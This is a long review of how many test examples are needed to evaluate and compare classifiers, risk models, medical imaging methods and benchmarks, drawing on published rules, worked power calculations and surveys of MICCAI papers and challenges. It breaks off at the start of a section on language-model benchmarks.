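Guyon and colleagues guarantee two things with 95% confidence for a test set of 10,000 statistically independent characters and an error rate of about 1%. The true error rate is at most 1.25E, where E is the measured error rate of the best recognizer, and a difference of 0.3E between two recognizers is significant. The first guarantee requires E to be no more than a fifth below the true rate. About 68 expected errors would be enough for that, and this test set gives about 100.

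The second guarantee has less margin. If the better recognizer makes 100 errors and the other 130, and they share almost no errors, they disagree on about 230 characters. McNemar's z is then 30/√230, or 1.98, just above the threshold of 1.96. But if 0.3 points were the true difference rather than the measured one, the measured difference would reach the threshold only about half the time. For 80% power, the paired formula gives about 20,000 characters when the recognizers share almost no errors. The original 10,000 are enough if they share more than half of the better one's errors.

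Guyon and colleagues suggest that 100 characters from each of 100 writers could supply the 10,000 independent characters. That holds only if all writers are about equally easy to read. If the writers' error rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point around the 1% average, the correlation between errors on the same writer's characters is only 0.01. But with 100 characters per writer, the design effect is 2, so the 10,000 characters provide about as much information as 5,000 independent ones.

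Guyon later generalised the rule to any score that is an average over examples, and Pavão quotes the result:

n = (σ² / μ²) × k² × 10^(2ν)

In this formula, μ is the mean error per example, σ is its standard deviation, k is the number of standard errors in the margin, and ν is the number of reliable digits wanted. The formula comes from setting k standard errors, kσ/√n, equal to μ/10^ν and solving for n. Each extra digit requires 100 times as many examples.

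The old rule is a special case. If each example is simply right or wrong, μ is p and σ² is p(1 − p), so σ²/μ² is (1 − p)/p. Setting one standard error to a tenth of the error rate means k = 1 and ν = 1, which gives

n = 100 × (1 − p) / p

The formula gives a minimum test-set size of 9,900 at an error rate of 1%, close to the 10,000 given by the simple rule, 100/p. At an error rate of 50%, it gives 100, half the simple rule's 200. Making the 95% margin of error a tenth of the error rate requires k = 1.96, which raises the minimum at 1% to about 38,000. The formula also applies to scores such as the average overlap between predicted and true tumour outlines, but not to AUC or F1.

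When one class is rare, Pavão advises organisers to base the calculation on the smallest class or to merge the smallest classes. If a class makes up 2% of the data and classifiers get 10% of it wrong, the rule requires 1,000 examples of that class, so a random sample would need 50,000 examples in total.

Speaker recognition, which identifies people by voice, has a looser rule than the rule of 100. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), which describes evaluation software for these systems, recommends Doddington's "rule of 30", under which a test should produce at least 30 misses and 30 false alarms at the threshold of interest. With 30 errors, the standard error is 18% of the error rate and the 95% margin is 36% of it. Like the rule of 100, the rule of 30 assumes independent trials.

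The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) instead sets an absolute target, recommending about 2,500 examples to keep the standard error of any accuracy within one percentage point. The standard error is largest at an accuracy of 50%, where it is √(0.25/2,500) = 0.01. A 95% margin of error of one point would take about 9,600 examples. At an error rate of 1%, 2,500 examples contain only about 25 errors, a quarter of what Guyon's rule requires.

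These calculations can also show that a test set is larger than it needs to be. In the blog post *Intelligent Testing In ASR*, Shmyrev (2010) describes a speech recognition project that held out a tenth of its recordings for testing. This test set contained seven hours of speech and took a very long time to process. From a table by Guyon and colleagues, he concluded that a quarter of it, 13,000 words, could separate two configurations half a point apart at a 10% error rate. By the paired formula, 13,000 words give 80% power only if the configurations disagree on at most about 4% of words. Two versions of one program might disagree that rarely, but errors on neighbouring words are probably correlated, so the test is likely to need more words.

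### Seventy-five to a hundred cases

Characters and words cost much less to collect than samples from patients. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2013) looked at a field where researchers typically have 5 to 25 independent cases per class. The task was to recognise five types of cell, including three lines of tumour cells, from Raman spectra, which record how a cell scatters laser light.

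The researchers had about 2,550 spectra, from which they drew small datasets of up to 25 cells per class to train classifiers. They tested each classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the small dataset, and also on the many spectra left over. About 20 training cells per class were enough to recognise some 90% of white blood cells, but testing needed far more. For the harder cell types, the cross-validation scores were too noisy to show how performance changed with more training data. Repeating the cross-validation 100 times did not help, because each repeat tested on the same 25 or fewer cells per class.

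Beleites and colleagues calculated how many test cases are enough. If a classifier recognises 90 of 100 cells, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 83% to 94%, which for their application ranges from "quite bad" to "really good". Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points takes 141 cells, or 153 if the sensitivity is 89%. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes needs 58 cells before the lower end of the interval reaches 95%.

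They conclude that testing a good but imperfect classifier usually takes 75 to 100 cases. This is best treated as a minimum, since they found that the interval from 100 cells was still too wide for a practical judgement. The range applies to each class, so a five-class problem needs 375 to 500 cases.

Comparing two classifiers takes more test cases than evaluating one. If an improved instrument raises sensitivity from 75% to 90%, but the old classifier was tested on only 25 cells, the power to detect the improvement cannot exceed 62%, however many cells are used to test the new one. With test sets of equal size, 80% power takes at least 100 cells per classifier. A paired test could use fewer, but it would require measuring the same cells again, which was impossible here.

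Beleites and colleagues also insist on counting patients or cell cultures rather than spectra. They had treated spectra as independent to get a large reference set, then checked how this affected their results. When they kept all the cells from a patient or culture on the same side of the split, sensitivity for the three tumour lines fell from 75–91% to 30–38%, compared with 20% for guessing. Counting only patients is the safe choice when nobody has measured the correlation within patients.

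### A hundred events, and why calibration takes more

Doctors use clinical prediction models to estimate a patient's risk of an event, such as a blood clot or death. Before relying on a model, researchers validate it on patients whose data were not used to develop it. They check discrimination, usually with the AUC (which this literature calls the c-statistic), and calibration, which is how well the predicted risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them have the event.

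A model can have a high AUC and still give misleading risk estimates. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, which estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUC was 0.91 (interval 0.89 to 0.93). Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors following the model would then advise even women at very high risk against advanced surgery.

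For years the standard advice was to have at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without. The literature review *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* reports that the original suggestion concerned a logistic regression model with six predictors. According to another review, *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, the advice was meant to give 80% power to detect that a model's performance differs from a preset value, such as perfect calibration. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large real dataset and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more.

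*External Validation Study of First Trimester Obstetric Prediction Models (Expect Study I)* needed about 2,500 women to reach 100 events per pregnancy complication, assuming each complication affected at least 4% of women. The study aimed for 2,750 to allow for dropouts.

Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, checked how precise the estimates are when a study follows the rule. One example was a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein), which about 22% of the patients had. They assumed the model's predictions were correct, simulated 1,000 validation studies of each size, and averaged the widths of the 95% intervals.

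| Measure | Width with 100 events | Width with 200 events | Target width | Events needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 85 |
| Observed ÷ expected events | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.2 (log scale) | 302 |
| Calibration slope | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 531 |

The calibration slope shows whether a model's predictions are too extreme. It is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 if the high predicted risks are too high and the low ones too low. With 100 events, a typical interval for a perfectly calibrated model runs from about 0.8 to 1.2, so the study could not rule out substantial miscalibration. Estimating the slope to within 0.1 required 531 events among 2,430 patients. Estimating the AUC required only 85 events, so the old rule was adequate for discrimination in this example.

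The calibration slope describes how the frequency of events changes with predicted risk, so it is hard to estimate when a model gives all patients similar risks. In simulations with a very narrow spread of predictions, Snell and colleagues found that the confidence interval for the slope was more than 1 wide even with about 500 events.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, therefore recommend calculating the sample size separately for each study. The researcher specifies the expected share of events, the AUC, the calibration and the distribution of predicted risks, usually taken from the study that developed the model. They then choose a target confidence interval width for each performance measure, calculate the sample size each requires, and use the largest.

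The example is a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will get worse, with 43% expected to do so and an expected AUC of 0.77. Net benefit, the last measure in the table, weighs the patients a model correctly flags for treatment against those it flags needlessly.

| Measure | Target width | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.1 | 347 | 149 |
| Observed ÷ expected events | 0.22 | 423 | 182 |
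| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 | 408 |
| Net benefit at a 30% risk threshold | 0.2 | 407 | 175 |

The second row can be checked by hand. The logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of about √((1 − φ)/(nφ)), where φ is the share of patients with the event. A width of 0.22 corresponds to a standard error of 0.056, which gives n ≈ 420 when φ = 0.43.

The study needs 949 patients, whereas the 100-event rule would give 233. Riley and colleagues simulated both sizes for a perfectly calibrated model. The observed event rates at a given predicted risk differed between studies by 20 to 25 percentage points with 233 patients, but by only 5 to 15 points with 949. They thought halving the uncertainty was worth the extra patients. A further increase to 2,137 patients, which would narrow the interval for the slope to a width of 0.2, brought only a small improvement.

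The tailored calculations also have weaknesses. Their inputs are guesses about a population that nobody has studied yet, and the required number rises if the patients vary less than expected. The target interval widths are subjective, as both papers acknowledge. A sample size calculated by simulation gives the target width only on average, so many studies of that size will have wider intervals. Still, the calculations' assumptions are explicit, unlike those of the 100-event rule.

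### Advice for medical imaging and language benchmarks

Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, recommend a test set of at least several hundred samples, "ideally thousands or more", with confidence intervals for the reported scores. They present this as recognised good practice, without deriving it, and say the question needs more research. At 90% accuracy, 300 patients give a margin of ±3.4 points and 3,000 give ±1.1. A test set of 300 is enough to describe one model roughly, but a study that compares similar models usually needs 3,000 or more.

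Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, want benchmarks to detect any difference between two models that matters in practice, and they accept a gain from 80% to 81% as a reasonable smallest difference. Citing Card and colleagues, they estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect this gain under typical conditions. The paired formula gives about 3,900 examples if the models disagree on 5% of them, but about 9,800 if they disagree on 12.5%, the rate predicted by the line that Card and colleagues fitted to GLUE results. A few thousand examples are therefore enough only when the two models make quite similar predictions.

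Improving accuracy from 98% to 98.1% removes one in twenty errors, the same share as improving it from 80% to 81%. If the models disagree on 1.6% of examples, as the fitted line predicts, detecting the smaller gain takes about 126,000 examples, 13 times as many as at 80%. Bowman and Dahl say that it takes two orders of magnitude more data. That would be right if the models disagreed as often as at 80%, because the gap is a tenth as large and the formula divides by its square. But models with accuracies of 98% and 98.1% can disagree on at most 3.9% of examples. In general, if disagreement shrinks in proportion to the error rate p, the number of examples needed to detect the same relative gain grows as 1/p, as in Guyon's rule.

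Even with the smaller factor, few benchmarks are large enough. Of the eight GLUE test sets that Card and colleagues examined, only QQP has more than 126,000 examples. Bowman and Dahl conclude that benchmarks have to become much harder, much larger or both. Harder questions help because models that already score near 100% can improve only by small absolute amounts. However, Bowman and Dahl reject collecting only questions that an existing model gets wrong, because a new model could then rank first by making different errors, without making fewer.

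### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images before companies can sell it. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) is the FDA's final guidance on testing this software. Under the underlying regulation, the test data must contain enough cases from important subgroups, such as patients with other relevant diseases and images acquired in different ways, to give performance estimates and confidence intervals for each. The regulation doesn't set a minimum number of cases. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA encourages companies to submit their study plans for comment before they start.

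The subgroup requirement can multiply the size of a study. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five points takes about 139 patients with the disease for each make of scanner. If the least common make accounts for a tenth of patients with the disease, a random sample has to include about 1,400 such patients.

An FDA draft of January 7, 2025, summarised by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers AI-enabled devices more broadly. The agency recommends that companies report the validation study's sample size, confidence intervals for all performance estimates, and the device's performance in important subgroups. It also asks whether the test data are independent of the training data, for example because they come from different hospitals.

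### The recommendations side by side

| Recommendation | Purpose | Metric | Number | What the number buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beleites and colleagues | Describe one classifier | Sensitivity for each class | 75 to 100 cases per class | Margin of ±6 to 7 points at 90% |
| *The BOSARIS Toolkit* | Describe one system at a threshold | Miss and false-alarm rates | 30 errors of each kind | Margin of ±36% of each rate |
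| Guyon and colleagues | Describe one classifier, compare two | Error rate | 100 ÷ error rate | Margin of ±20% of the rate |
| *Dive into Deep Learning* | Describe one classifier | Error rate | About 2,500 | Standard error of at most one point |
| Varoquaux and Cheplygina | Evaluate medical imaging models | Any | Several hundred, ideally thousands | ±3.4 points with 300, ±1.1 with 3,000, at 90% accuracy |
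| Events rule | Validate a risk model | AUC and calibration | 100 events, 100 non-events | AUC ±0.045, calibration slope ±0.23 in the thrombosis example |
| Riley and colleagues | Validate a risk model | Mainly calibration | Calculated, 949 patients for covid-19 | Calibration slope ±0.15 |
| Bowman and Dahl | Compare two models | Accuracy | A few thousand | Detects 81% against 80% if the models are similar |
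| Pavão | Rank many contest entries | Any | About 10,000, more for close entries | A stable order on most AutoDL datasets |
| FDA | Decide whether a device may be sold | Performance in each subgroup | A criterion, no number | An interval for each important subgroup |

Recommended test-set sizes differ largely because they serve different purposes. A hundred examples can give a rough estimate of one classifier's performance, but detecting a one-point lead over another takes thousands, and testing all pairs among 20 models takes about 2.6 times as many. These requirements all come from the same standard-error formula.

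The recommended minimums differ partly because authors disagree about how much uncertainty is acceptable, which statistics cannot settle. Beleites and colleagues and Varoquaux and Cheplygina both give advice on testing medical classifiers, but their minimums differ several-fold. An interval 13 points wide is progress for a laboratory with 25 cells per class, while a hospital choosing a product may need much more precision. Authors also differ in whether they require a measured gap to be significant, as Guyon and colleagues do, or a true gap to be detected with high probability, which takes about twice as many examples.

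### Planning a test set

For a new benchmark, it is better to calculate the test-set size than to use any of the fixed numbers. Suppose a team is collecting leaf photographs for models to label as diseased or healthy. The best existing model is right 90% of the time, and the team wants to compare six new models with it.

1. **Choose the smallest difference that matters.** The team decides that growers would not switch models for a gain of less than two points. A one-point difference would quadruple every number below.
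2. **Estimate the disagreement rate.** The team runs two existing models on validation photos of 300 different plants, and exactly one of them is right on 24, or 8%. The Wilson interval for this rate runs from about 5% to 12%, so the team plans for 12%.
3. **Compute the number for one comparison.** The paired formula gives 7.85 × 0.12 / 0.02², or about 2,350 photos. With the 8% from the pilot it would have been 1,570.
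4. **Adjust for the number of models.** Six comparisons with the same baseline lower the significance level from 5% to 0.83% under the Bonferroni correction. The threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.64 standard errors, and the factor 7.85 becomes (2.64 + 0.84)², or about 12.1. The team now needs about 3,630 photos. If it also wanted to compare the new models with one another, there would be 21 comparisons and the number would be about 4,500.
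5. **Adjust for clustering.** The team plans to take five photos of each plant. It has no data on the correlation within plants, so it assumes 0.2, which gives a design effect of 1.8. The final figure is about 6,540 photos of 1,300 plants. With one photo per plant, it would need only 3,630 photos but almost three times as many plants.

If only 10% of the photos show diseased leaves, the test set will contain about 650 of them. Assuming the models also disagree on 12% of these, the smallest difference in sensitivity that the benchmark can reliably detect is about 6.3 points. Detecting a two-point difference would take ten times as many diseased leaves, so the team should deliberately collect more or accept the 6.3-point limit. If the team reports AUC, the Hanley–McNeil formula replaces the paired formula in step 3 and uses separate numbers of positives and negatives.

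When the budget is fixed, the same calculation gives the smallest detectable difference in accuracy. With 2,000 photos, five from each of 400 plants, that difference is about 3.6 points. With one photo from each of 2,000 plants, it is 2.7 points. The team can publish this figure with the benchmark so that users know which gaps on the leaderboard are too small to interpret.

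## How far do medical imaging studies and challenges fall short?

Medical imaging datasets are small by machine learning standards. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a list of sixteen "large" open collections, the smallest of which covers 267 people. Researchers usually train and test on the same collection, so only part of it is left for testing.

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined the results of all 347 papers whose main task was classification or segmentation at the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Two researchers read each paper independently. Segmentation means outlining a structure such as a tumour, and it is usually scored with the Dice similarity coefficient (DSC). The DSC is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 for no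 overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 126 | 221 |
| Papers with a separate test set | 65% | 76% |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Middle half of test sets | 98 to 4,970 | 25 to 223 |
| Median lead of the best method over the second | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (DSC) |
| Papers with a significance test | 13% | 10% |

More than 80% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods and printed the best scores in bold. The median classification test set meets the recommended minimum of several hundred images, but it is too small for comparing similar models. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of images and one's true accuracy is one percentage point higher, McNemar's test would detect the difference on only about 11% of test sets of that size.

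### The probability that a lead is false

Most papers report too little for a reader to run the missing test. Christodoulou and colleagues therefore estimated the probability, given the reported scores, that a paper's second-ranked method is truly at least as good as the first-ranked one. They call this the probability of a false claim. It cannot exceed 50%, because the first-ranked method has the higher measured score.

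For two classifiers, the calculation needs their accuracies, the test-set size and the share of images that both models get right. Papers don't report that share, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated it by running five model architectures on 12 medical imaging tasks, including X-rays, ultrasound and skin photographs. The median was 67%.

Suppose a paper reports accuracies of 81% for method A and 80% for method B on 500 images.

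1. If both are right on 67% of the images, A alone is right on 14% (70 images) and B alone on 13% (65 images).
2. Before seeing any results, the calculation treats every combination of the four possible outcomes (both right, only A, only B, neither) as equally plausible. This is a flat prior.
3. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the counts. The result is a probability distribution over the true shares of images that only A and only B get right.
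4. A computer draws many pairs of shares from this distribution and counts how often B's share is at least as large as A's. Here that happens in about 33% of draws, so the probability of a false claim is 33%.

A formula can replace the simulation. Only the 135 disagreements affect the probability of a false claim, which with a flat prior is exactly half the mid-p value of McNemar's test. A 5% probability of a false claim corresponds to a mid-p value of 10%, so the 5% limit is easier to meet than the usual significance level. Christodoulou and colleagues stress that the interpretation differs, because a p-value is calculated assuming that the new method is no better, while their figure is the probability that it is no better, given its observed lead.

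For segmentation, they divided the gap between the mean DSCs by its standard error and looked up the result in Student's t distribution. The standard error depends on the spread of each method's scores across images, which they estimated from the method's mean score, and on the correlation between the two methods' scores. They took the correlation from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a contest in which 19 methods outlined structures in ten organs. The median correlation there was also 0.67, by coincidence.

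Only 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers reported enough detail to be included. The probability of a false claim was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It was above 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers.

### What those percentages mean

A claim with more than a 5% probability of being false can still be true, and at 10% it is true nine times out of ten. Of the 43 classification papers, about 25 have a probability between 30% and 50%, 12 between 5% and 30%, and six below 5%. Adding up the lowest and then the highest possible values gives an expected 8 to 16 false claims. The same calculation for the 131 segmentation papers gives about 12 to 31. So on the study's own assumptions, most of the first-ranked methods are better than the second-ranked ones, but in most classification papers the evidence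 is too weak to show it.

The percentages also depend on the assumed agreement, which comes from other models and other data. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the calculation with the lower and upper quartiles of their agreement values, 47% and 83%, and concluded that the results were robust. But two accuracies limit how often both models can be right. If A has 81% and B 80%, the share must lie between 61% and 80%. Where an assumed value fell outside the possible range, they replaced it with the nearest limit. For this example, the calculation gives:

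| Images that only one model gets right | Split between A and B | Probability of a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 195 (lower quartile, replaced by 61%) | 100 to 95 | 36% |
| 135 (median, 67%) | 70 to 65 | 33% |
| 51 | 28 to 23 | 24% |
| 25 | 15 to 10 | 16% |
| 9 | 7 to 2 | 5.5% |
| 5 (upper quartile, replaced by 80%) | 5 to 0 | 1.6% |

The replacement matters more when accuracy is high. If both models are right on more than about 84% of the images, the median of 67% is too low to be possible, so the calculation assumes that the two models never make the same mistake. Above about 92%, all three assumed values are too low, and the robustness check repeats the same calculation three times. Real models often fail on the same difficult images, so the method probably overstates the risk of a false claim for accurate models.

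Correcting this would lower the 86%, but the typical paper would probably still exceed the 5% threshold. A one-point lead on 500 images is five images, and the probability stays below 5% only if the models disagree on seven images or fewer, or 1.4% of the test set. Two variants of one model might agree that closely, but two different architectures rarely would.

The probability of a false claim also depends on the prior. If the measured lead is one point with a standard error of one point, a flat prior gives a 16% probability. If new methods are on average no better than old ones and true gaps are typically about a point in either direction, the probability is 24%. If new methods are typically one point better, give or take a point, it is 8%. We cannot determine statistically which prior is right for a field that publishes mostly successes.

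Other simplifications make the estimates too low. The calculation takes the reported scores at face value, although researchers may have tried several versions of their method on the test images and reported the best. When a paper had only two sets of data, Christodoulou and colleagues accepted a "validation" set as the test set, though researchers often use validation data to tune their models. The formulas also treat images as independent, which they are not if several come from one patient.

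### How many images a one-point lead needs

Christodoulou and colleagues also simulated larger test sets. For a lead of 0.01 in accuracy, a paper needs at least 4,000 test images, eight times the median, to reduce the probability of a false claim below 5%. For a lead of 0.01 in DSC, it needs about 620, ten times the median.

The figure of 4,000 agrees with the standard error for a paired comparison if the models disagree on about 15% of images, but it applies to a measured lead of one point. Detecting a true lead of one point with 80% power in the usual two-sided test takes about 11,800 images at that disagreement rate, more than 20 times the median.

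Segmentation needs fewer test images than classification because the DSC is a graded score. A classifier is either right or wrong on an image, so the difference between two classifiers on one image is −1, 0 or +1. If exactly one of them is right on 15% of images, these differences have a standard deviation of 39 percentage points. Two segmentation methods usually get similar scores on the same image. If each method's DSC has a standard deviation of 10 points across images and the correlation between them is 0.67, the differences have a standard deviation of only about 8 points. With 62 images, the standard error of the mean difference is then about 1 point for segmentation and 4.9 for classification.

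Christodoulou and colleagues explain this by the amount of information in each image, which provides one right-or-wrong answer in classification but one per pixel in segmentation. That is true, but the pixels of an image form a cluster, and a method that misidentifies a patient's anatomy gets thousands of them wrong at once. Labeling more pixels in the same 62 images would show little about how the methods perform on other patients.

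Even with this advantage, 62 images are too few to reliably detect the leads that papers report. Under the assumptions above, a one-point lead has a 17% probability of being false, and the test set can detect only gaps of about 2.9 points or more with 80% power. Detecting a one-point gap with the same power would take about 520 images.

### Confidence intervals are almost absent

*Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, found that 54.8% of the 221 MICCAI segmentation papers it reviewed did not report any uncertainty. Only one paper gave confidence intervals for its scores. About a fifth gave a standard deviation, but 61.7% of those papers did not explain how they had computed it.

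Papers need to explain how they computed a standard deviation because it can measure different kinds of variation. The 2025 study found only five segmentation papers, and no classification papers, that gave the standard deviation across the images of an independent test set. Others computed it across cross-validation folds or training runs, which does not measure the uncertainty from the choice of test images.

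Christodoulou and colleagues reconstructed the missing intervals by estimating each method's standard deviation from its published mean. Methods with a high mean DSC tend to vary little from image to image, since a score cannot exceed 1. The researchers modeled this relationship by fitting a curve to 189 pairs of means and standard deviations from the Decathlon. They then checked the estimated interval widths against the actual ones in 56 past challenges, and the typical difference was 0.0024 for test sets of more than 20 cases.

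Of the 221 papers, 77 reported enough to estimate a confidence interval for the best method's Dice similarity coefficient (DSC). The median interval was 0.03 wide, three times the median lead of 0.01 over the second-ranked method, and the widest was 0.31. In 64.9% of these 77 papers, the second-ranked method's score lay inside the first-ranked method's interval.

Some of the 64.9% of second-ranked methods that fall inside the leader's interval are still significantly worse than the leader, because the comparison is paired. At a correlation of 0.67, a lead becomes significant at about 1.6 standard errors of a single score, while the interval extends two standard errors. Christodoulou and colleagues treat the width of an interval and the comparison of two methods as separate questions. They argue from the intervals that a field that treats a gain of 0.01 as progress should be concerned when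 it knows each score only to within about 0.015.

### Small studies report better results

Varoquaux and Cheplygina combined 478 studies that diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain images and found that studies with more participants tended to report lower accuracy. This also held for the most useful clinical question, which patients with mild symptoms will get worse. Noise from small test sets would not produce this trend on its own, because it would scatter the accuracies of small studies around those of large ones.

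Selective publication would produce this pattern, because a score from a few dozen patients can easily be ten points too high, and researchers are more likely to write up a high score than a low one. Varoquaux and Cheplygina also point out that large studies are closer to real-life conditions. Larger samples tend to include more varied patients and scanners, which makes the task harder. The comparison does not separate the two explanations, but either way, readers should discount a high accuracy from a small study.

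### Noise and the winner's lead in eight Kaggle contests

Public challenges avoid some of these problems, because the organisers hold the test images and score everyone the same way. Varoquaux and Cheplygina studied eight medical imaging contests on Kaggle, five on diagnosis and three on segmentation. They asked whether the winners' leads were larger than the chance differences between test sets.

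For each entry, they subtracted the score on the public part of the test set from the score on the private part. They call the spread of these differences over all entries the evaluation noise. They compared it with the winner gap, the difference in score between the best entry and the one at the top-10% mark, which is roughly the 39th in a contest with 394 entries.

They judged that the top entries had reached diminishing returns in six of the eight contests. In five of these, the noise was larger than the gap between the winner and the top-10% entry. In the sixth, on outlining collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) in X-rays, scores fell from the public to the private set by more than that gap. The winner clearly improved on the top-10% entry only in the contests on covid-19 and on outlining nerves in ultrasound images.

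The article names only four contests with excessive noise: lung cancer, schizophrenia, prostate cancer and bleeding in the skull. The total of five is probably right, because five, one and two add up to eight. The named contests already include five on diagnosis, counting covid-19, and two on segmentation, so the missing one should be on segmentation.

An earlier version of the analysis, *How I failed machine learning in medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2021), covered four of the eight contests and listed their sizes. It called one of them "lung tumor segmentation", but the contest's web address shows that it was about pneumothorax.

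| Contest | Test images | Entries | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia, MRI | 120 | 313 | Noise exceeds the winner gap |
| Lung cancer, CT | at most 1,000 | 394 | Noise exceeds the winner gap |
| Pneumothorax, X-ray | at most 6,000 | 350 | Drop in scores exceeds the winner gap |
| Nerves, ultrasound | 5,500 | 922 | Winner gap exceeds the noise |

The two smallest contests, one on schizophrenia and one on lung cancer with a million dollars in prizes, were too noisy to separate the top entries. With 60 patients and 60 healthy people, an AUC of 0.90 has a margin of ±0.057, and each part of the schizophrenia test set had fewer people than that.

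The spread of the differences between public and private scores is a reasonable measure of the chance error in a ranking, because it reflects only the error that can change the order. A harder private set lowers all the scores together, which shifts the differences without spreading them out. If the two parts of the test set are equally large, the standard deviation of the differences is about the standard error of the gap between two entries on one part.

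It probably overstates the noise among the leaders, because it includes weak entries, whose errors differ more than those of similar top models. But the winner's curse also makes the winner gap too large on average. The finding for the pneumothorax contest is weaker than the others. Varoquaux and Cheplygina interpret the drop in scores as overfitting, but a harder private set could also cause it, and a drop common to all entries would not affect the ranking.

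In an essay for the OECD, they concluded that the top algorithms in most of the contests are not meaningfully better or worse than one another. That fits the noise analysis, but a contest that cannot separate the top entries does not show that they are equal.

### Rankings in 150 biomedical challenges

Most medical challenges have far fewer test cases than Kaggle competitions. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) covers 150 challenges held through 2016, with 549 tasks. The median task had 20 test cases, usually three-dimensional scans, and the middle half had between 12 and 33. Only 6% of the tasks reported a statistical test, and 23% did not report the number of test cases.

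With 20 scans and the assumptions used above for the DSC, a challenge can reliably detect only gaps of about five points or more. To see how much rankings depended on the choice of test cases, Maier-Hein and colleagues obtained each algorithm's score on each case from the organisers of 13 segmentation challenges held in 2015. They dropped 25 of the 124 tasks because they had a single test case and others because they had fewer than three algorithms. For each of the remaining 56, they redrew the test cases 1,000 times with replacement and recomputed the ranking each time.

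In rankings by mean DSC, the winner's first place was stable in only 21% of the tasks. It was stable in 11% with the Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest distance between the predicted and true outlines, and in 9% with a version that ignores the most extreme 5% of distances. These distances depend on a few badly drawn points, so they vary more from case to case than an overlap score such as DSC does.

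When teams were ranked by DSC, 15% of the non-winning teams in the typical task came first in at least 1% of the redraws. Leaving out a single case sometimes changed the winner, and in one task 67% of the non-winning teams could reach first place that way.

Some of the instability in rankings came from the choice of metric and from who drew the reference outlines, not from the number of cases. In one task, the algorithm that ranked last of ten by the Hausdorff distance ranked first by the modified version. In 13 comparisons between two annotators of the same images, taken from only four tasks, the order of the algorithms changed in two with the DSC, six with the Hausdorff distance and eight with the modified version. A larger test set would make the ranking for each metric and annotator more precise but would not settle which metric or annotator to trust.

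Entrants could also exploit gaps in the rules on missing results. In 82% of all tasks, the organisers did not say how they treated missing results, and some left them out of the average. Maier-Hein and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the 419 losing algorithms in the 2015 tasks would have won if their teams had submitted only their most plausible results.

The top teams' success is not all luck, though. *Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann and colleagues) found that highly ranked teams stood out for designing their methods around the metrics and analysing the cases where those methods failed. Challenge organisers judged that 43% of the winning algorithms exceeded the state of the art and that 11% completely solved the problem, but organisers have reason to think well of their own challenges.

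### Rules for reporting

Maier-Hein and colleagues asked organisers to publish the full design of a challenge in advance, using a list of 53 items that includes the number of test cases, the handling of uncertainty and the statistical tests. MICCAI tried a reduced list of 40 items for its 2018 challenges and required organisers to complete at least 90% of it. All 16 submitted proposals completed 98% or more. The earlier tasks in the survey had reported a median of 62% of the full list, so the compulsory form improved reporting, at least at the proposal stage. But organisers only had to state the number of test cases, with no minimum.

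MICCAI also has a checklist that asks papers to report a measure of variation alongside each average. The 2024 study found that more than half of the 2023 segmentation papers reported no variation, so the checklist had little effect on them. The FDA recommends that device makers report confidence intervals, but its guidance is not binding.

Later guidance has mostly concerned how to analyse results. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, released free software for showing the uncertainty in challenge rankings. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, a catalogue of common mistakes, warns that organisers who ignore the stability of a ranking may pick the winner by chance. The most recent guide, a 2025 book by Albrecht, Andreoletti and colleagues, covers the design and judging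 of AI competitions in general. Pavão, one of its editors, recommends about 10,000 examples for a stable ranking. Few medical challenges could collect that many patients, and segmentation challenges would not need to. At the spread assumed above, about 520 scans would be enough to detect a one-point difference in DSC between two methods, though that is still 26 times the median test-set size in the survey of challenges.

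## Are language-model and agent benchmarks large enough?

Language-model test sets aren't limited by a shortage of patients, as medical ones can be, and older benchmarks have thousands of questions. Many newer ones have a few hundred or fewer. Their tasks are harder and often meant for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The leading models have also moved closer together in performance, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and smaller gaps take larger test sets to detect.

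### Sizes and gaps in late 2026

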